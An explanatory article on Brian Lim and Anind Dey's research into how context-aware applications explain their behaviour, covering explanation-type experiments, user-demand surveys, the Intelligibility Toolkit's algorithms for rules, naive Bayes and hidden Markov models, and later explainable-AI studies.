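# Brian Y. Lim and Anind Dey on explaining context-aware applications: user demand, the Intelligibility Toolkit and uncertainty

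## What is an intelligible application, and which explanations help people understand it?

A context-aware application senses or infers a user's situation, such as place or activity, and adapts without waiting for an instruction, as when a phone mutes itself during meetings. Intelligibility is the application's ability to show users what it has sensed or inferred, how it did so and what it is doing in response. Between 2009 and 2011, Brian Y. Lim, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his adviser Anind Dey studied how such applications could explain their behaviour to people without technical training. They tested which explanations improve understanding, surveyed which ones people ask for, wrote a toolkit that generates them, and examined what happens when the application's inferences are uncertain.

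Lim completed his doctorate in 2012. The National University of Singapore lists him as an associate professor of computer science and head of its Ubicomp Lab, which works on explainable AI and ubiquitous computing (building computers into everyday surroundings). Dey has been a dean in Seattle since 2018, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Information School celebrates 25th anniversary in style* (2026).

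### Why sensing and acting leave users guessing

Suppose the owner of the self-muting phone has a meeting in her calendar, but it is cancelled, and she misses a call while sitting at her desk with the radio on. She didn't press anything, and she can't see whether the phone relied on the calendar, the microphone or her location. She therefore doesn't know whether to delete the calendar entry, turn off the radio or take the phone in for repair. With ordinary software, a person gives a command and sees the result, but this phone acts automatically on implicit inputs, without a command from her or a visible result.

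In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argued that an application that acts on an inference should show its users what it inferred, the evidence for it, and what it is doing. They reasoned that the right action often depends on things sensors can't detect, such as a person's mood or her relationship with a caller, so users have to remain the judges of what the application does, and they can't judge what they don't understand. They gave the example of a thermostat. Someone in a hot room who sees a reasonable setting on the dial can work out that the air conditioner has failed. If the dial were hidden, the air conditioner would be much harder to live with, even though it would cool just as well.

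Bellotti and Edwards were replying to a software framework by Dey and two colleagues that separated applications from the components that sense and infer. They objected that an application built that way has no access to the reasons for its inputs and so cannot pass those reasons on. Their essay contains no measurements and leaves open how much displaying the reasons would help.

In *How it Works* (2007), an early field study of that question, Tullio, Dey and colleagues mounted screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen used a colour between red and green to show an estimate of whether the manager was open to interruption. A statistical model of each manager, trained on hourly self-reports, made the estimate from signals such as keyboard activity and sound. Over six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers'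 staff about how they thought the screens worked. One group saw only the colour, while the other also saw up to three of the sensor readings that contributed most to it.

One worker believed throughout the study that the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office. When the screen showed red and the manager was free, the worker assumed she had forgotten to press the key. This worker was in the group that saw the sensor readings, and took them for reasons the manager had given to justify her choice. The other participants' theories were less surprising but about as stable. People dropped some wrong ideas about which sensors the system used, but their understanding of the mechanism barely changed, whether or not they saw the readings. With only eight people split between two displays, the study could not rule out a modest benefit from the readings. Tullio and colleagues thought the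 likely problem was that the readings showed the inputs but not how the system combined them to produce the colour.

### Five questions and a small decision tree

An explanation of how inputs combine must draw on the decision model, which is the set of rules or the trained classifier that turns an application's inputs into its output. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and a programmer can write it by hand. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, where each result leads to another test or an output. A learning algorithm can build the tree from recorded examples by finding tests that separate the outputs well. With either model, a person can follow a single case from the first condition to the output, and the list of conditions met on the way is the trace.

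The muting phone might run on a decision tree with three tests. The first is whether the calendar shows a meeting now. If it does, the phone checks for voices nearby, and mutes if there are any and rings if there are none. If the calendar shows no meeting, the phone checks the time, and mutes after eleven at night and rings before then. A program can use this one tree to answer five questions about the missed call.

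| Explanation type | The user's question | Answer from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the application doing? | The phone is muted. |
| Why | Which conditions led to that? | The calendar shows a meeting and there are voices nearby. |
| Why Not | Why did it not do something else? | It did not ring, because the calendar shows a meeting and the room is not quiet. |
| How To | What would it take to get a chosen output? | For the phone to ring: a meeting and no voices, or no meeting and a time before eleven at night. |
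| What If | What would happen with different inputs? | With the radio off, the phone would ring. |

What and Why questions are about the present case. How To starts from an output and finds every set of inputs that would produce it, and What If runs the decision tree on inputs the user makes up. Bellotti and Edwards had already asked designers to let users find out what an action would do, which is effectively a What If question. Lim and Dey's later work covers more types than these five, as well as other kinds of decision model.

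### The 2009 experiments

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared explanation types in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), using two experiments with 211 online participants. Participants first studied 24 examples of a system's inputs and outputs. Some could get one type of explanation as they studied, and a comparison group got none. Everyone then took tests without the explanations, to measure what they had learned, because a person who can still see an explanation might just read the answer off the screen.

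In the first experiment, 53 people studied a system that recognised whether someone was exercising. In the second, 158 people studied a system whose inputs and outputs had labels with no everyday meaning. They were split into five conditions (Why, Why Not, How To, What If and no explanation), with about 32 people in each. The second experiment produced clearer results.

| Condition (abstract labels) | Accuracy | Trust | Seconds per test question |
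|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | 3.26 | 26.3 |
| Why Not | 74.2% | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| No explanation | 61.7% | 2.46 | 17.0 |

Seeing Why explanations raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with seeing no explanation, a large effect for a few minutes of study. How To and What If explanations brought no comparable gain. People who had seen Why explanations also took roughly 50% longer on each test question. They probably spent the extra time thinking, since they had nothing extra to read during the test. Checking a learned set of conditions one at a time takes longer than guessing, which is all that someone who has learned little can do.

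In their discussion, Lim and colleagues say that both Why and Why Not explanations raised trust. Compared with no explanation, average trust was higher for both, but the difference was statistically significant only for Why.

### Why the explanations differed

The abstract labels addressed a problem with the exercise system. Most adults already know that a fast pulse goes with exertion, so a participant could answer many questions about exercise without learning anything about the system. This prior knowledge raises the scores of people who saw no explanation, which narrows the measured difference between them and people who did. It can also mislead participants when the system's thresholds differ from what common sense suggests.

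*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, a later paper by the psychologists Celar and Byrne (2023), showed both effects directly. They gave people the same underlying cases under two sets of labels, one for an app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit to drive and one for an app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. After studying 16 cases with explanations, people predicted the drink-driving app's decisions with 66% accuracy and the chemical app's with 56%. When the researchers reversed all of the apps' decisions, so that every one was wrong, people did worse with the familiar labels. Prior knowledge had affected people's predictions in both cases. Removing it, as Lim and colleagues did, isolates the contribution of the explanation but makes the study somewhat less realistic, since people who use a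 real exercise tracker know what exercise is.

The gap between Why and Why Not is odder, because the two explanations were logically equivalent. When a system has only two outputs, the reason it did not give one is the reason it gave the other. In the phone's tree, "muted" and "did not ring" are the same event, explained by the same trace. But a Why Not explanation leaves the learner more work. A Why explanation links conditions to the output that occurred, so the learner can remember the link and use it to predict the next output. After a Why Not explanation, the learner must first work out which output those conditions did produce, and may make a mistake or skip this step.

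Research on counterfactual explanations ("if she had eaten, she would have been under the limit") lends this some support. Celar and Byrne argue that people at first think of one possibility when they read a "because" statement, but of two when they read a counterfactual, the facts and the alternative. The counterfactual is richer but takes more effort to process. That effort does not always lower performance. In their first experiment, with 177 people, counterfactual and "because" explanations led to equally accurate predictions of the app's decisions. In their second, people decided for themselves whether to drive or to handle the chemical, and counterfactuals helped them more than "because" explanations did.

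Because the system had only two outputs, the study also could not show the main strength of Why Not explanations, which is brevity. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two reasons remain, that it had a card and that it preferred to use that one. Naming the alternative removes the reasons that are irrelevant to the choice. A Why Not question can shorten explanations in the same way when a context-aware application has many possible outputs. Lim and colleagues' result applies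 to Why Not answers that have the same content as Why answers but are worded more awkwardly.

How To and What If explanations differed from the other types in content, but also in being interactive. Participants had to choose an output to ask about or make up a set of inputs. Someone who does not yet understand a system is likely to struggle to pick informative inputs, and can use several tries on cases that all take the same path through the tree. Why and Why Not explanations did not require this skill, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether any weakness of How To and What If came from the information itself or from how participants had to get it. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for a bird-identification model, found that interactive controls let people find what they were looking for and explore beyond the task at hand, but that some of the controls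 overwhelmed them.

Later experiments gave people counterfactuals directly, so they didn't have to choose a question, and the results are mixed. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used a design similar to the 2009 one, with 40 training cases followed by 40 test cases without explanations. Their 127 participants were right 63.6% of the time after seeing counterfactuals, 61.4% after "because" explanations and 59.0% after statements of the outcome alone. Only the difference between counterfactuals and outcome statements was significant. People trusted the system more after counterfactuals than after "because" explanations, the opposite of what the 2009 results would suggest. In a loan-decision study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people given counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations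 less well than people given explanations based on the applicant's features.

The 18-point advantage for Why is harder to find in this later work. One reason may be that some of the later explanations reveal less of the model. Warren and colleagues' "because" statements named one feature out of five ("because he drank 5 units"), whereas a full trace lists every condition on the path, and a few traces reveal a small tree almost completely. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices from ten features with the help of an AI. People made better estimates with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but only when the counterfactuals gave a range of values, much as the conditions in a tree do, rather than a single point. People then had to predict the AI's own output without explanations, which is the task closest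 to what Lim and colleagues tested, and no group did better than any other. Winikoff, too, found no clear benefit from explaining, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The 2009 result is good evidence that people can learn a small, fully specified decision model from its traces, but the later experiments give much less reason to expect the same gain for models too large to lay out in a few conditions.

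## What do users want explained, and when?

In the experiments on learning, the researchers decided which explanation each participant could see. Designers have to make that choice for their users, because an application that answered every possible question about itself would give them too much to read. In *Assessing demand for intelligibility in context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) used two experiments to find out which explanations people ask for, which they consider important when offered, and whether receiving them satisfies people.

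### Four applications and 54 scenarios

The experiments covered four applications: a message filter, a system for monitoring family members remotely, a reminder application and a tour guide. Participants read scenarios about the applications, rather than using them, and said what they would want to know. There were 54 scenarios in total.

Lim and Dey looked at five circumstances that might change what users want explained. One was inappropriateness, where the application's behaviour did not suit the situation, as when a filter holds back an urgent message. Another was criticality, or how much is at stake. A family monitor that misses a fall does more damage than a tour guide that picks a dull museum. The other three were whether the application supported a goal of the user's, recommended a course of action, or relied on outside sources, such as a weather service. Users have different reasons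 to ask in each case. For example, they want to find the fault when a filter has just hidden an urgent message, but want grounds for following or ignoring a recommendation.

### What people asked for in their own words

In the first experiment, 250 people answered in free text, and in 72.5% of cases they wanted some information. The table shows how often they asked for six of the types, with an example of each for a message filter. These frequencies measure elicited demand, which depends on people thinking of the question themselves.

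| Type | Example | Elicited demand |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did it hold back this message? | 19.0% |
| How | How does it decide which messages to hold back? | 13.4% |
| Control | How can I make it let my sister's messages through? | 10.0% |
| Why Not | Why didn't it let this one through? | 8.2% |
| Certainty | How sure is it that I'm busy? | 1.7% |
| What If | What would it do if I were at home? | 0.5% |

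How questions are about the application's general logic, so they are broader than the How To questions of the earlier experiments. Control questions, which are about changing what the application does, came up more often than Why Not questions, so many people wanted a way to fix the application as well as an explanation of it.

People asked almost no Certainty or What If questions. They may have had no interest in them, or the questions may never have occurred to them. Few people in 2009 had used an application that displayed its certainty or let them try made-up inputs.

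### What people valued once they were offered it

In the second experiment, Lim and Dey asked 610 participants directly how important it was to have a given question answered (the solicited demand) and how satisfied they were. The experiment covered eleven explanation types and included a comparison group that received no explanation.

Some types that people had rarely volunteered now scored well. Output (what the application does or produces) averaged 5.62 out of 7 for importance, and Certainty averaged 5.25. So people had rarely asked for Certainty at least partly because they hadn't thought of it.

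Importance ratings have their own weakness, because respondents can rate everything as important. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked 400 people about 13 kinds of information that a generative AI system might provide. Average ratings ran from 3.97 to 4.75 out of 5. End users rated a label disclosing the use of AI 4.33. But when respondents had to pick the three most useful kinds of information for an everyday task, only 14% picked the label, and only 7% of end users picked it for a question about health. If Lim and Dey had forced a similar choice, Output and Certainty might have seemed less important.

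Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference between what people ask and what they value, either. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that they would want to ask. The participants then rated the importance of the questions they had thought of themselves. "Why" questions were the fourth most common of twelve categories, at 9.8%, but had the second-lowest importance, 3.58 out of 5. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, made up only 6.1% but were rated most important, at 4.01. People seem to ask readily about what they have just seen, but care more about what could go wrong next.

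Elicited demand is the better guide for designers deciding which questions to make easy to find, because people will look for those. Solicited demand can identify useful information that the application should show without being asked, since few users will look for it.

### The trouble with Why

People asked "Why" more often than any other question about the application's reasoning, and Why explanations helped most in the learning experiments. But in the second experiment, people who received Why explanations were 0.36 points less satisfied than the comparison group. Certainty explanations, which almost nobody had asked for, raised satisfaction by 0.33 points.

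Lim and Dey suggested a "valley of expectation", in which an explanation raises people's expectations of the application and, if it answers only part of what they want to know, leaves them less satisfied than no explanation would. They call it a valley because a sufficiently full explanation would bring satisfaction back up. The idea fits the contrast with Certainty fairly well. "Because you were in a meeting" prompts the reader to ask how the filter knew and why meetings matter, whereas "95% certain" answers a narrow question that the reader had not expected to have answered.

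*MetaExplainer* (2025) shows a hint of the same pattern in a system that produces several types of explanation. More than 90% of its 20 study participants responded positively about trust and about having their curiosity satisfied, but only 67% said that the system met their overall needs, mainly because of remaining doubts about how the explaining system itself worked. The explanations thus prompted a demand for more explanation, although this doesn't show that people would have been happier without them.

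A simpler possibility is that some of the explanations were better than others. Lim and Dey wrote them by hand, and a Why answer can easily be obvious, vague or hard to believe. It is much harder to present a percentage badly. The percentages were also all above 90%, so some of the gain from Certainty may have come from how high they were. Lim and Dey suspected that low values would do harm.

Later work confirms that people react to the quality of an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's answers using either its reasoning or a summary of that reasoning. They found the reasoning unhelpful on 36% of questions and the summaries unhelpful on 43.6%, and in those cases they trusted the answers less. Most of those answers were wrong, so trusting them less helped the participants. The study measured trust, not satisfaction,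 but it shows that a disappointing explanation can make people think less of what it explains.

A well-written Why answer can have the same effect if the application's reason was bad. Suppose a filter held back an urgent message because the sender's name resembled an advertiser's. An accurate explanation would give the user another reason to be annoyed. Designers at IBM told Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020, *Questioning the AI*) that explanations sometimes exposed reasoning that users found wrong, oversimplified or outdated, which put them off the product. If this happened in Lim and Dey's scenarios, the drop in satisfaction was a sign that the Why explanations were informative.

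The use of imagined scenarios may also have made Why explanations seem less useful. A reason is valuable largely because a person can act on it, for example by deleting an old calendar entry, and someone reading a scenario has nothing to fix. A certainty figure can reassure a reader who takes no action. The form of a scenario also affects what people ask. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, 36% of participants' questions about written reports concerned details of what the robot had done, compared with 16% for videos, where people could see those details. The percentages in Lim and Dey's first experiment must similarly depend on how much information each scenario already included.

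The survey also asked people what they would like to know, which suggests that they ought to want something, so 72.5% is probably too high for everyday use. But the wording doesn't account for all of the demand. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) describes earlier research that found needs for explanation in 1,730 app reviews, which people had written without a researcher prompting them. Some reviewers asked for an explanation outright, and others described a problem that an explanation could have eased. The survey's wording also doesn't explain why the answer to the most popular question lowered satisfaction.

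Uneven quality and unwelcome reasons both seem more likely to me than a general valley, because they require no assumptions beyond what is already known about how people read explanations.

Researchers would find a valley only if satisfaction fell and then recovered as they gave people more complete Why answers. The 2009 figures show only the fall. They are also little help in judging whether high stakes change satisfaction, because the paper's remarks about critical situations are hard to reconcile with the numbers in its table.

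### Choosing explanations for UbiGreen

Lim and Dey turned their results into a design procedure and worked through it for UbiGreen, a phone application that senses how its owner travels and rewards greener trips by changing a picture on the screen. The designer starts with the application's circumstances, uses them to identify the explanations people are likely to want, and then decides whether the application should provide them.

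UbiGreen supports its user's goal of travelling in a greener way, and little is at stake if it misreads a single trip. It will sometimes do so, because buses and cars can produce similar readings on a phone's sensors, and the user will then see a picture that doesn't match what she did. From a Why explanation, she would learn that the phone had recorded a car journey. A certainty figure would show that this was a guess, and a control would let her correct it.

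Designers may find it harder to decide whether to offer How explanations. These were the second most common request in the first experiment, but Lim and Dey worried that people who knew how UbiGreen worked could earn the reward without travelling in a greener way. A designer might therefore leave out an explanation that users want if it would defeat the purpose of the application.

Leaving out the general rule gives only limited protection against gaming, since people can work it out from enough Why answers, as participants in the learning experiments did. Gaming also matters less here than it would for an insurance discount based on driving, because a UbiGreen user who cheats mostly misleads herself.

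### From explanation types to question lists

When interest in explaining machine learning grew in the late 2010s, researchers had many new techniques but little guidance on which ones users needed. Liao and colleagues organised the techniques by the questions they could answer. They took How, Why, Why Not and What If from Lim and Dey's work, then added what would have to change about a case to get a different prediction and how much could change without affecting the current one. Questions about the system's input, output and performance brought the total to nine categories.

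Liao and colleagues then used the list in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. Why and Why Not often ranked near the top, and users of every product had raised such questions, typically after a surprising result. What If and the related questions about changing a case ranked lower, and only three of the 170 user questions raised in the interviews were of this kind. Liao and colleagues did not take this as proof of low interest, citing Lim and Dey's finding that people's demands can change once they know a type of explanation exists. Several practitioners could also see uses for What If when they considered it.

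Performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, and the practitioners dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. This conflicts with the high rating for Certainty in 2009, perhaps partly because the people at IBM were speaking on behalf of users and partly because they had seen users struggle with real scores, which are less comforting than a set of figures above 90%.

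The list was also incomplete, since 46 of the 170 questions fell outside its categories. Almost half of those were too specific to one product to be of general use, but the rest included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant and how other people had fared with it. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the approach into a procedure in which a team starts from users' questions to choose the explanation technique, the design and the evaluation. The UbiGreen example started from the application's features instead. This is quicker, but it relies on the new application's users resembling the people in the original scenarios.

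### What people ask of current AI systems

People who use generative AI still want explanations, but they also want help deciding whether to believe the output. When Smith and colleagues asked all 400 respondents to choose the three most useful kinds of information for a low-stakes task, 74% chose an explanation, 64% chose sources and 48% chose an indication of confidence. None of the most common requests in 2009 closely resembled a request for sources. A chatbot's answer is usually a claim that people can check elsewhere, but they can't look up whether an application should have muted their phone.

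The figure for confidence is far above the 1.7% of 2009, but most of the difference could come from the method, since Smith and colleagues gave people a list to choose from. Free-text answers are a fairer comparison. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, showed them sample explanations of generative AI and asked whether they wanted to know more. Many did not, but those who did asked how to check results, how accurate the systems are, where the information comes from and how the systems affect society and the environment. One wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and another which categories of answer are more reliable. These are questions about certainty in people's own words, although the respondents had just read that AI makes mistakes, which no doubt helped bring the subject to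 mind.

Stakes also matter, as Lim and Dey supposed when they included criticality among their circumstances. The share of end users who wanted to know what a system should and should not be used for rose from 12% in Smith and colleagues' low-stakes task to 44% for a health question. The same people answered both, so the rise can't be due to differences between groups. But the two tasks also differed in subject, and policymakers' choices changed much less when they moved to a high-stakes task of their own. The policymakers were still judging a chatbot's answer, while AI developers, who had to choose between models instead, became more interested in matters such as audits and testing. The explanations people want seem to depend at least as much on what they are deciding as on how serious the decision is.

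Household robots are closer to the applications of 2009, because they sense their surroundings and act in them. The most common questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' study were about the details of what the robot had done (21.4%), what it was able to do (12.6%) and how well it had done its task (10.7%), all more common than Why questions. What If questions about possible difficulties made up about 4%, compared with 0.5% for What If in 2009. Part of the increase must come from the instructions, which required four questions per scenario, two of them going beyond what the participant had just seen. Among people who knew little about robots, 23.3% of questions were about the details of the task, compared with 15.7% among those with more experience, who asked more about potential problems. A survey of first-time users may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people will ask after a year.

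Certainty remains the clearest unmet demand. Smith and colleagues converted the importance of each kind of information to a 100-point scale and subtracted the percentage of people who said their AI tool provided it. For end users, the gap for certainty was 55 points, compared with an average of about 35 across all 13 kinds of information. The subtraction mixes two measures, so the exact size of the gap means little, but certainty was also among the largest gaps for developers and policymakers.

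A general warning does not give users this information either. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. The phrase "AI can make mistakes" drew 1.5 likes for every dislike, while "Verify the results" drew 4. Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and some complained that having to check everything defeated the point of using it. They wanted to know which answers to check and how to do it quickly. The IBM practitioners had found the same information missing from a bare confidence score.

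## How does the Intelligibility Toolkit generate explanations?

An application that makes a new decision every few seconds has to generate its own explanations, because researchers can't write them by hand as they can for a survey. For *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2010), Lim and Dey reviewed 114 context-aware applications and found four main decision models: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models. Their Intelligibility Toolkit, a Java library, generates eight types of explanation from these models.

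### Naive Bayes and hidden Markov models

Rules and decision trees decide each case by checking a list of conditions, while a naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of each possible output, or class. It multiplies the class's share of the training examples (the prior) by the probability of each observed input given that class. It then scales the results to add up to one, which gives a posterior probability for each class, and picks the class with the highest.

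Multiplying in this way is correct only if the inputs are independent of each other once the class is known, which is the assumption that "naive" refers to. If two motion readings always rise together, the second adds no new evidence, but the classifier counts both, so its probabilities become too extreme.

A hidden Markov model also accounts for time by representing a person as moving through a series of states that no sensor observes directly, such as cooking and then eating. Each state makes some sensor readings more likely, and each transition from one state to another has a probability. An opened fridge is therefore more likely to lead the model to infer cooking if the person was probably cooking a minute ago than if she was probably asleep.

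### Eight types of explanation

Lim and Dey chose the toolkit's explanation types partly based on their findings about what users ask for. Inputs explanations list the data the application uses and their current values, and Outputs explanations list everything the application could produce. The other types are What, What If, Why, Why Not, How To and Certainty.

The toolkit can answer Inputs, Outputs, What and What If questions in the same way for every decision model, because it only has to list the model's inputs and outputs or run the model. How it answers the other four types of question depends on how the model works.

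| Type | Rules and decision trees | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Why | The conditions that led to the output | The evidence for the output from the prior and from each input |
| Why Not | The conditions that failed for the other output | The difference in evidence between the two outputs |
| How To | Every set of conditions that gives the output | Input values that together give the output enough evidence |
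| Certainty | For a tree, the share of training examples on the same path that had this output | The posterior probability |

### Widgets, Enactors and the path of a question

The toolkit extends Dey's Context Toolkit, which Salber, Dey and Abowd modelled on the widget libraries of graphical interfaces (*The Context Toolkit*, 1999). Just as a programmer can put a scroll bar on the screen without writing code to track the mouse, a programmer can use a context widget to get a fact, such as who is in a room, without handling the details of the sensing. In a later overview of the software, also titled *The Context Toolkit*, Dey and Newberger list applications built on such widgets, including a mailing list that forwards messages only to people who are in the building.

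Hiding the details makes applications easier to build but, as Bellotti and Edwards objected, harder to explain. *Support for context-aware intelligibility and control* acknowledges this difficulty, since engineers often create the sensors and learning systems long before a particular application, or separately from its interface. Interface designers therefore need some structured access to the underlying logic.

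Enactors provide that access. According to the Context Toolkit's *Package context.arch.enactor* page, an Enactor contains the application's logic and simplifies getting data from widgets. Its References describe the widgets it needs, and its Parameters are adjustable values in its rules. One example, from the *Class EnactorParameter* page, is the level of movement that turns on the lights, which can differ from room to room. Lim and Dey did not include Control among the eight explanation types because Parameters already let developers offer users control.

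Suppose a messaging program lists its user as available, and she asks why. Her question goes through four components:

1. The Querier takes the question and passes it on in a form the software can process.
2. The Explainer, which contains the algorithms for the Enactor's kind of decision model, works out the full answer.
3. The Reducer shortens the answer.
4. The Presenter turns it into text or a picture.

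A developer can replace one component and keep the rest. A phone and a wall display could use the same Explainer with different Presenters, and a new kind of decision model needs a new Explainer but not a new interface.

### Working out an answer from rules

In Lim and Dey's availability example, the program marks a person as unavailable under this rule:

Unavailable = (latitude near the office AND longitude near the office) OR in a meeting

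Our user is sitting and is not in a meeting. Her longitude is near the office's but her latitude is not, so she is somewhere north or south of the office. The program marks her as available.

To answer "Why not unavailable?", the Explainer checks each group of conditions that would have made her unavailable and picks out what failed. The answer is that her latitude is not near the office's (from the location group) and she is not in a meeting (from the other group).

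A Why answer needs a rule for "available", which is the negation of the rule above:

Available = (latitude not near AND not in a meeting) OR (longitude not near AND not in a meeting)

Only the group that includes latitude holds, so she is available because her latitude is not near the office's and she is not in a meeting. This matches the Why Not answer, as it should when there are only two outputs.

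To answer "How could I become unavailable?", the Explainer returns both groups from the original rule: be near the office in latitude and longitude, or be in a meeting. From where she is, she could become unavailable by moving to the office's latitude or by starting a meeting. The fact that she is sitting appears only in the Inputs answer, because no rule uses it.

Logicians call an OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form. A decision tree is already in this form, since each path is an AND and the paths that end in the same output form an OR. The toolkit can therefore treat rules and trees alike, but the form can become very long. If ten separate pairs of conditions could each make someone unavailable, the negated rule would have up to 1,024 groups of conditions. A Why answer would need only one of these groups, but a full How To answer would list them all.

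### Weighing evidence in naive Bayes

Every input to a naive Bayes classifier affects the result at once, so there is no path to report. The Explainer instead calculates a weight of evidence, a score for how strongly an input pushes the classifier towards or away from an output. If there are N classes and f stands for the observed inputs, the total evidence for class i is

g(i) = N log P(i|f) − Σⱼ log P(j|f)

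where P(i|f) is the posterior probability of class i, and the sum runs over all N classes, including i itself. This is the same as comparing class i with each class in turn and adding up the logarithms of the ratios.

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of a posterior is the log prior plus the log probability of each input, minus a quantity that is the same for every class and cancels out of g. What remains is one term for the prior and one for each input, or feature, fₖ:

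prior term = N log P(i) − Σⱼ log P(j)

feature term = N log P(fₖ|i) − Σⱼ log P(fₖ|j)

The feature formula printed in the 2010 paper has a wrong index; this version follows from the definition of g.

In an invented example, a phone distinguishes sitting, standing and walking, and has recorded all three equally often, so the prior terms are zero. The phone is lying on its side, which has a probability of 0.5 when its owner sits, 0.2 when she stands and 0.1 when she walks. It is also swaying slightly, which has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the same activities. The table uses natural logarithms, and some totals are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

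| | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Evidence from lying on its side | 2.53 | −0.22 | −2.30 |
| Evidence from swaying | −0.69 | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Total evidence, g | 1.83 | 1.16 | −3.00 |

Lim and Dey treat a positive total as the mark of the chosen class, which is right only for two classes, where g is the logarithm of the odds. With more classes, a positive total means only that a class is more probable than the geometric mean of all the posteriors. That mean is about 0.27 here, so standing also has a positive total, although the phone did not choose it. A nearly impossible class lowers the mean. If the phone could also recognise swimming, and gave it a posterior of 0.0001 taken from walking's share, even walking would have a positive total, of about 3.9.

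The toolkit's Why Not answers avoid the problem because they use the difference between two totals. The sums cancel, leaving N times the logarithm of the ratio of the two posteriors, which is positive exactly when the first class is more probable. The total for sitting is 0.67 higher than the total for standing, because the phone's position adds 2.75 in favour of sitting and the swaying subtracts 2.08.

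If each class were instead compared with all the others combined, the sign of the score still wouldn't identify the most probable class, because sitting, with a posterior of exactly one half, would score zero. Unlike g, this score also generally doesn't split into one term per input, because the alternative is a mixture of classes. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) later based explanations on weight of evidence and adapted it to models with many inputs and more than two classes.

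### Evidence over time

For a hidden Markov model, the logarithm of the probability of a whole sequence similarly splits into one term for the starting state, one for each transition and one for each sensor reading at each moment. An explanation can therefore show a user which reading mattered and when, and how much of the inference came from what she was probably doing just before.

This assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the readings at a given moment depend only on the state at that moment. To give each sensor its own term, the toolkit must also assume that the sensors are independent of each other given the state. Real households often break these assumptions. For example, a fridge door closes because someone opened it earlier, whether or not she is still cooking.

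The number of terms also grows quickly. Ten sensors read once a minute for ten minutes produce a hundred terms, before counting transitions.

### The three demonstrations

Lim and Dey built three applications with the toolkit. One sets a person's instant-messaging status automatically and explains the decision tree behind it. Another uses naive Bayes to recognise physical activity from a phone's motion sensor, and its explanations show the evidence from each feature of the signal. The third uses sensors around the home and a hidden Markov model to infer what someone is doing, so it has to explain evidence spread over time.

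Together, the applications use quite different sensors and models, which is good evidence that the design is general enough to generate the eight types of explanation. Lim and Dey did not test the explanations on users in this paper, so the applications don't show whether users benefit. They ran user tests later with Laksa, a phone application they built with the toolkit.

Such tests are most clearly needed for the phone recogniser. An explanation that attributes "walking" to the signal's energy along one axis is correct, but few phone owners could use it.

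### What shortening costs

Full explanations are often too long to read, so most applications will need a Reducer to shorten them. Some cuts lose no information. For example, if a path through a decision tree requires speed to be above two and later requires it to be above five, the earlier condition is redundant.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a definition that helps to separate harmless cuts from harmful ones. They look for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and which loses that guarantee if any input is removed. In the availability example, the latitude and the absence of a meeting form such a set. If the Reducer dropped the meeting condition, the user would read that she is available because she is away from the office. She might then wrongly expect to stay available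 during a meeting elsewhere.

Shortening a list of evidence is riskier, because the omitted items can support the opposite conclusion. In the phone example, a Reducer that kept only the largest item in the Why Not answer would show 2.75 in favour of sitting over standing, when the true margin was 0.67. Every number shown would be correct, but the user wouldn't realise how close the result was. A safer Reducer would add up the omitted evidence and show it as a single item, which would take one more line on the screen.

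### What the toolkit leaves unexplained

Lim and Dey name several gaps in the toolkit, including that it doesn't explain ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. An ensemble of a hundred decision trees produces a hundred traces for one decision, and a user can't read them all or easily see which ones mattered.

The Toolkit's explanations also start from the inputs to the decision model, after other software has processed the raw signal. For example, a phone's motion sensor produces a stream of accelerations, which the application reduces to averages and measures of energy before classifying them. If that step distorts the signal, the explanation will accurately describe evidence based on a distorted value.

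Infrastructure faults, such as a dead sensor or a lost network connection, are also outside the Toolkit's scope. In *PervasiveCrystal*, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues describe a museum visitor who waves at a screen that should play a film when it detects motion. When nothing happens, he asks why and learns that the system sensed no motion. He then finds the unplugged camera cable himself. The answer narrowed his search only because he knew that he had moved. Someone at home who reads that the heating is off because nobody is there can likewise infer a fault, but the owner of a phone with a faulty motion sensor doesn't directly know what the sensor should have read.

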